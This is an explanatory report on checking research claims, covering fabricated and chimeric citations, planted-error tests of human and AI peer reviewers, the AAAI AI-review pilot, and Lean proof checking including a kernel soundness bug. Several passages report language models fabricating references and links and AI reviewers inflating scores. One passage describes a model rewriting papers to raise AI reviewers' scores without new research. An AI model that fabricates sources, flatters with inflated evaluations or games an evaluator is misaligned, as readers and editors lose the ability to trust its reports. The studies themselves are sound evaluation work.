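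Some fabrications are harder to catch because they combine parts of real works. İlter calls these chimeric references and found nine among the 13. One gave the correct identifier for a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A tool that checked only the identifier would have accepted it.

The databases may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that don't seem to exist and are listed only because other papers cite them.

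Web links are simpler to check, because a program can try to open them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports a test of ten models and research agents, which are systems that run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links led to pages that had probably never existed, since they did not open and the Internet Archive had no copy. The two research agents were at opposite ends of this range, with 13.3% for Google's, which is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

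The link-checking tool mentioned earlier removed most of the dead links, reducing their share from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because websites block automated visitors. Most of the unclassified links in a sample worked.

### Reading the source

After finding the source, a checker still has to determine whether it supports the claim. This means identifying which claim the citation belongs to, getting the full text, which may be behind a paywall, finding the relevant passage, and judging whether it is strong enough to support the claim. Mogull describes an article that said blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) were not associated with later cancer, citing a study that had found no association with breast cancer. The two statements use almost the same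 words, and a database lookup would not catch the error.

Existing systems do this with mixed success. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarizes several tests:

- Citation accuracy on DRBench, a set of research tasks, ranged from 78% to 94% across systems.
- The best research agent on another test, DRACO, scored only 65% for the quality of its citations.
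- SemanticCite, which reads the source and classifies how well it supports a claim, was right 84% of the time.
- CiteGuard, which attributes claims to papers, scored 68%, close to the 70% that people achieved.

These scores measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Newer models may do better. The human score shows that the task is also hard for people.

An imperfect checker could still be useful for finding quotation errors because they are so common. Suppose that 17 of an article's 100 citations are wrong, and that a checker correctly identifies 84% of the wrong ones and 84% of the right ones. It would find about 14 of the errors and raise about 13 false alarms, so roughly half of its warnings would be justified. A checker with the same accuracy would be almost useless for finding fabricated references, which are so rare that nearly every warning would be false.

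Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg" and that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations are the bigger problem. In medicine, quotation errors in general also appear to be more common than fabricated references. About 8% of citations in medical articles have major errors, while even on Zhao's higher estimate, about 0.3% of references in PubMed Central do not exist. Most of the studies behind the 8% figure predate language models, so people made these errors without AI.

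Neither kind of check would have exposed the main bias in the research on beta amyloid. The four favored papers existed and reported evidence for the claim, so a citation to one of them could pass both checks. A checker would have had to search for the six papers that authors rarely cited to discover the bias.

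## Peer review by people and by AI systems

A specialist in muscle disease might have known about the six rarely cited papers on beta amyloid. Journals try to get that kind of knowledge through peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who point out problems and advise on whether to publish it. Reviewers are usually unpaid and see the manuscript but not the laboratory notes behind it, so they depend more on their own judgement than a magazine's fact-checker does.

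### How many errors reviewers find

The medical journal BMJ has run planted-error tests, in which researchers insert known errors into a text and count how many the reviewers find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review.

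Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, meaning that a trial did not assign patients to treatments purely by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the context of the study.

The researchers had randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and the trained groups did only slightly better afterwards. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may improve error detection slightly. Two of those studies tested emails reminding reviewers to check for items that a paper should report. The reminders probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

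Planted-error tests can understate reviewers' ability to find errors. In Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test recalls naming three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted more, but the journal never asked. Such a review gives an editor enough reason to reject the paper, but in a planted-error test the reviewer gets credit for only three errors.

### What several reviewers add

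Journals rarely rely on one reviewer. Three reviewers who each find 29% of the major errors would together find about 64%, or nearly six of the nine, by the earlier formula for independent checkers.

Three reviewers would probably find fewer, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of noticing each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors, but three reviewers together now find only 4.9 on average, because they often find the same easy ones.

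A single serious flaw can be enough to get a paper rejected. If half of all reviewers notice biased randomization, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of three reviewers will notice it. Peer review may therefore be fairly good at keeping out bad papers, even though it misses too many errors to ensure that accepted papers are correct. But authors can send a rejected paper to another journal without fixing it.

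Defenders of peer review also point to editors, who read the manuscript themselves, and to readers, who can criticize it after publication. Together these checks catch more errors than any one of them alone, but the quotation errors described earlier got past every check before publication. Another argument for peer review is that authors take more care when they expect it. A planted-error test can't measure this benefit of accountability, because the researchers add the errors after the authors have finished writing.

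### How much depends on who reviews a paper

Reviewers also judge whether a paper is important enough to publish, and they often disagree about this. NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on the choice of reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes the second experiment, in which two independent committees reviewed 10% of the papers submitted in 2021. They disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process, which is consistent with the first experiment, in 2014.

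A small disagreement rate can change half the list of accepted papers because the conference rejects most submissions. Suppose each committee accepts 230 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 230. Each then accepted 115 papers that the other rejected, so only half of each list appears on the other. If both had picked 230 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 354 and shared about 53. The committees did much better than random selection, but an author near the borderline would have good reason to think luck played a large part.

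In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence revisited the 2014 experiment and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, a higher score did not predict more impact over the following seven years. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but good ones badly. Scores may have failed to predict impact partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to predict from. Citations, a common measure of impact, are also a doubtful guide to quality, as the beta amyloid papers showed.

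The NeurIPS experiments measured disagreement, not errors. Two committees can agree that a paper's results are correct and differ over whether anyone needs them.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

Researchers have recently tested AI systems with planted errors too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, with help from Claude. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. For example, Litvak removed a statistical step that one paper's analysis required.

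Litvak ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. A language model then compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors. Some of the results were:

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
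| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second review helped only when a different system did it. Refine.ink ranked only in the middle on its own, but it found more of the errors that the best single model had missed than any other system did.

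Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. Litvak lists results for eleven systems, and all eleven missed the same seven out of 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would all have missed the same error less than once in 5,000 cases.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the information about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system pointed out the omission. An inserted mistake often contradicts something else in the paper, but a reviewer can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there. A checklist might catch some omissions, much as a short program caught violations of a journal's instructions in Ozaki's test.

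The ranking is hard to interpret because Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in its best run, and only about one in seven matched a planted error. The other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers or been wrong. Systems that commented more generally found more errors, so some of the difference between them may reflect how many comments they make. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, and warns against drawing conclusions from small gaps between systems.

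### Graded errors and false alarms

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all published after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the originals. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, at most one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency, for a total of 357 errors. The errors could be subtle, clear or blatant. For instance, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

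The researchers tested twelve systems, including one of their own called Skepthical. It has separate parts that run code to check numbers, use algebra software to check equations, and download the cited papers to see whether they support the claims. The other systems included single models with either a one-sentence request for a review or 978 lines of instructions adapted from Skepthical's. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that could run code and download papers if it chose to. The table gives detection rates for some of the systems:

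| System | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 20.9% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
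| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2% | 28.9% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9% | 15.6% | 28.8% | 34.4% |

In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. This seems to be because Skepthical had to download the cited papers. Claude Code had access to the same papers but never opened one. Similarly, the search agents described earlier often failed to open a page that contained the answer.

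In machine learning, Skepthical had no such lead. A reader with general knowledge of the field could catch about a third of the citation errors there (14 of 45), such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, compared with only four of 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seemed better, since they caught more of the errors that should have required reading the source. Retrieval helped mainly when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. With only 45 citation errors in each field, though, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more.

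Having the source also did not guarantee that a checker would use it well. Skepthical had the cited papers but missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics.

Instructions mattered as much as tools. Claude Code only read the astrophysics papers and replied when given the short request, but with the long instructions it wrote 21 substantial programs to check them, and its detection rate more than doubled. The choice of model also mattered. On the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11.9%.

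The worst results came from OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews. It found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, its own field. Its size explains some of this, but training a model to write like a reviewer evidently does not teach it to check a paper.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues checked the problems each system reported in the clean copies. In astrophysics, every system except two small open models had fewer than 9% of its reports clearly false. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, or about seven false reports in 30 papers. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

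These rates are encouraging, but they depend on the judgments of other AI systems. A panel of models decided which complaints were false, and complaints it found ambiguous did not count as false. Skepthical's own mathematics software judged the mathematical complaints, so a mistake in that software could make Skepthical's false alarms look like real errors. A human checked the models' detection verdicts for only one paper. Skepthical's overall lead is also fragile. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, which is statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%.

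### Why the scores of people and models don't compare

GPT-5.5's 71% and the BMJ reviewers' 29–33% come from tests too different to show that AI systems are now more than twice as good as human reviewers. The BMJ's reviewers were looking for major flaws in medical trials, while some of the errors in the astrophysics test were typos or small differences between numbers. Many of the AI systems were explicitly told to look for errors and could make dozens of comments. The BMJ's reviewers were busy people writing an ordinary review, and they could stop when they had found enough to reject the paper.

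With other models and errors, the comparison would favor people. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper. They did worse when they could see the figures, though half of the reviews they wrote without seeing them described figures anyway. Both models are old and much weaker than the best ones.

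Planted errors may also differ from those authors make. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into AI papers and asked human raters to look at 50 of them. The raters thought 34% of those 50 did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. An awkward sentence could alert a reviewer who would have missed a genuine error. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same papers and instructions, and would count false alarms for both.

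### AI reviews at a large conference

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviewing on real submissions in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system wrote all of them in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper.

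A language model went through each paper in five stages:

1. It assessed the paper's story, meaning how the authors framed the problem and their contribution.
2. It looked at the presentation.
3. It considered whether the experiments supported the claims, and could run Python code to check.
4. It checked the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, again with code.
5. It searched the web for related work to judge the paper's significance.

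The model then combined its findings into a draft review, criticized the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Next, an automated check flagged reviews that might be a concern, and people inspected those.

To test the system, the researchers made 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted flaw. The full system found 63.9% of the flaws, while the same kind of review from a single prompt found 42.9%. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%). The stage devoted to significance found 53.3% of those flaws, but some were left out of the final review.

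Authors and committee members also filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising issues they had not considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor problems and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, they complained most often about poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

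Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey is better evidence that people liked the AI reviews than that the reviews were correct. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to take part. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they have more reason to resent a human review because it came with a score that could get their paper rejected. Consistent with this, the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors. Because every paper received an AI review, the pilot could not show whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions.

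### The case against AI reviewers

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that current AI systems should not write reviews. It acknowledges that human reviewers make many mistakes, but says that different people make different ones, which partly cancel out. If the same few models review every paper, they will make the same mistakes everywhere.

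As evidence, they compared the text of 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had classified as fully AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did (0.486 against 0.467, where 1 means identical). The difference was much larger when the researchers had models review 60 papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers averaged 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Some version of the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

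The researchers used a single prompt for these reviews, which must have made them more alike. Reviews with similar wording can also find different faults. In Litvak's test, pooling different models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, so the models didn't all find the same errors. But repeated runs of one model found nothing new, which supports the worry about a conference using one model for everything.

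A second objection is that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving their research. Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper and an AI review of it and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, cost about 25 cents per paper, and involved no new experiments. The model mostly changed the style, adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". Some rewrites also included new interpretations that the results did not support. Human reviewers may reward polished writing too, and the experiment did not include them for comparison. But an author who finds wording that raises the score from one copy of a model can expect it to work on every other copy.

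The third objection concerns the scores in the real ICLR reviews. For 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review, the researchers tested how well each kind of score predicted acceptance. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

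This evidence is weaker than it looks. It is partly circular. The people who made the decisions had read the reviews, most of which were written by people, so the human scores helped cause the decisions they "predicted". Papers had about four reviews each on average, and only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions, which makes it steadier. A person also submitted each AI-generated review and may have chosen its score. Finally, the NeurIPS experiments suggest that about half the acceptances at such a conference would change with different reviewers, so predicting the decision is not the same as recognizing a good paper.

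There is better evidence that AI reviewers are too generous. In the researchers' own test, GPT gave papers an average score of 7.3, Claude 6.1 and human reviewers 4.3. Alharbi found that Qwen and Pixtral gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of papers, including papers that people had clearly rejected. An AI review with a useless score can still contain a correct objection, which may be why the AAAI conference left scores out of its AI reviews.

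### AI feedback for human reviewers

AI can also check reviewers' work instead of replacing it. At ICLR 2025, an AI system read reviews written by people and suggested improvements. Baumann and colleagues praise the study as a good example of a large randomized trial. They report that it covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. The feedback was assigned at random, so the organizers could fairly compare reviewers who received it with those who didn't, which was impossible at AAAI. However, the 27% figure doesn't show whether the feedback helped reviewers find more errors in the papers, since they could revise a review without finding any more.

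NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that comes closer to measuring quality. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with a model they can use as they like, or with a model that helps in a structured way. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, then rate the reviews without knowing which method produced them.

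## Mathematical proofs checked by referees and by computers

Referees of mathematics papers have an advantage over other peer reviewers, because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it. They still miss errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it only eleven years later. A computer can check a proof far more thoroughly than a referee can, if somebody first writes it in a language the computer can process.

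### Why mathematicians believe a proof

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites Kempe's mistake among many others. The three computer scientists argued that a written proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. A mathematician first explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it plausible, a draft circulates, referees read it, and a journal publishes it. Other mathematicians then restate the theorem in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own work. They come to trust the theorem if it survives this without leading to a contradiction.

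One of the paper's own examples shows that careful reading can miss an error. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results, so at least one proof had to be wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and each was eager to find an error in the other's, but neither did. The matter moved forward only when a third group found a new proof that supported the Americans.

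The paper's real target was program verification, proving by formal logic that a program meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. Nobody would read the verification, explain it to a friend or reuse it, so they saw no reason why anybody should believe it. They also thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question.

Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that the paper made some excellent observations but set up a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. Later developments partly contradicted the paper. In the early 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, researchers developed model checking, in which an algorithm tests whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. But Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification,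 conceded in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that people must read a formal proof before they can reasonably believe it. They could instead trust a program that checks proofs, if they had good reasons to trust the program.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, consisting of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

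*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no serious error but had run out of energy. The full proof did not appear until 2006, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists corrections to it.

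Hales had meanwhile announced a project to write out the whole proof in formal logic so that a computer could check every step. The team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took the equivalent of about 20 years of one person's work and that the proof is about 500,000 lines long. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), an ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours. That statement reduces the conjecture to three large calculations, which computers also had to check.

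The referees had been right to believe the proof. The formal version removed most of the remaining doubt, but few theorems would justify the effort it took.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians' favorite is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which according to Hales has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems. Mathlib's contributors constantly use one another's proofs, although De Millo and colleagues had predicted that no community could form around formal verifications because nobody would have a reason to use anyone else's.

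To see what the software checks, take a very simple theorem: if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. In Lean, it looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It says that p and q are propositions, and that "p and q" (p ∧ q) implies "q and p" (q ∧ p). The second line is the proof, which works as follows:

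1. Suppose we have a proof of "p and q", and call it *h*.
2. The right half of *h* proves q, and the left half proves p.
3. The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions, in order, and combines them into a proof of "the first and the second". Given a proof of q and then a proof of p, it produces a proof of "q and p".

A small part of Lean called the kernel works out what each piece proves and compares the result with the statement. If someone wrote the two halves in the opposite order, they would prove "p and q" instead, and the kernel would reject the proof even though any human reader would know what the author meant. A proof of a deep theorem may take millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

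The kernel therefore checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote it, and it rejects any incorrect step. Human readers do depend on reputation. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", in which researchers can't check every result they use and so rely on authors they know and journals they trust. This is Hardwig's problem from the start of the report, and in mathematics, checking by computer can now replace much of that trust.

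An author can still try to cheat by using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for any missing proof, or by assuming the conclusion as an extra axiom. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` makes an unproved goal disappear from the screen. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a careful user checks that the list contains only the standard axioms.

### When the kernel has a bug

Readers of a computer-checked proof rely on the kernel that checks it instead of on the author, but a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel.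 Such a bug is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one false statement can be made to accept any statement. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

The proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, written separately in another programming language. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developer had already fixed one of them, so only an outdated copy was vulnerable. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design, so its agreement would have been little evidence that the proof was correct.

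According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. This is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would do harm only if it affected that particular proof.

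### Proofs by AI in 2026

Formalizing a proof used to take longer than finding it, but AI has changed this. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, 26 times the length of the Kepler proof. But length does not measure quality, as shown by an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

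AI systems have also found new proofs and supplied Lean versions of them. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture on October 18. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Matei Coiculescu released proofs that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time even when no outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

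Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the three November results in order of how well mathematicians had "digested" them, starting with the Euler equations. The table keeps that order and adds OpenAI's October result at the top:

| Result | Who found it | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI's model | Written proof by the model, and Lean |
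| Breakdown of the Euler equations (fluids without friction) | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI | Readable paper, and Lean |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations (fluids with friction) | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI | Paper that still needs work, and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with an internal AI model | Lean only |

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and came without a paper, so no referee could have reviewed it in the usual way. Yet confirming it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several kernels then accepted the proof,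 using a plain export so that malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the kernel nanoda took less than half an hour.

The check was still a joint effort, but the volunteers contributed computers and attention to detail and did not have to follow the argument. Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes.

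### Whether the formal statement means what it should

Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, discusses what a Lean check does and doesn't establish. It gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

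People would soon notice that slip because no proof of the statement could succeed. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No such n exists, so the statement would be true but cover no cases, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

Finding such errors takes an expert who can read the statement and every definition it relies on. Mathlib already had the definitions needed for the Riemann hypothesis. Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, required about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is an AI system's proof of it.

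Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counts as having code, the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI has retracted three papers from the release, all without Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the code made a difference, since three papers chosen at random would all have lacked it about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17).

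Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raises a related objection to OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. He argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, and that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal language. If he is right about the mismatch, readers can't rely on the Lean check as evidence that the written argument is correct. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem would still be true, because the Lean proof establishes it by another route. An expert can also still check a particular formal statement, despite his general result.

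De Millo and colleagues pointed out this problem in 1979. Turning an informal requirement into a formal one always involves an informal step, which no formal check can cover.

### Understanding and credit

A correct proof may still teach mathematicians very little. Henry Yuen had worked on a problem in quantum information for years before OpenAI announced a solution. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is supposedly a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. For the Riemann proof, mathematicians have to extract the strategy from the code before they can explain it or apply it elsewhere. This work is much of what De Millo and colleagues meant by a social process, and it now begins after everyone knows the theorem is true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic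 about AI but warns that formalizing everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

The Lean kernel also can't establish who first had the idea for a proof it confirms. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied it. On the social network Mastodon, Tao (2026) traced the method behind Buckmaster and Alpöge's September results back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

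### Why most facts don't have a kernel

A proof assistant checks what follows from axioms and definitions. A claim such as "The bridge opened in 1937" does not follow from any axioms. Lean could check that if a newspaper is accurate and reports that the bridge opened in 1937, then the bridge opened in 1937. But the uncertain parts are whether the newspaper is genuine and whether its reporter got the date right, and checking those requires evidence from the world. A model that runs code to check a calculation has the same limitation, because correct arithmetic on wrong figures gives a wrong answer.

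Software is the main exception, because a program is already a formal object. One can prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order. What a large system should do is harder to state formally. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for uphill and downhill. A proof could show that the software applies the rates in its specification, but a clerk would still have to compare the specification with the labor agreement.

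## Group discussion among people and among models

A proof assistant can check an argument only after someone has written it in a formal language. People more often test an argument by putting it to someone who disagrees. Although people tend to recall less together than they would separately, groups can reason much better than individuals.

### The four-card problem

The best-known example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the claim is true of these four?

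Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would disprove the claim. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because any letter behind it is consistent with the claim.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to American undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

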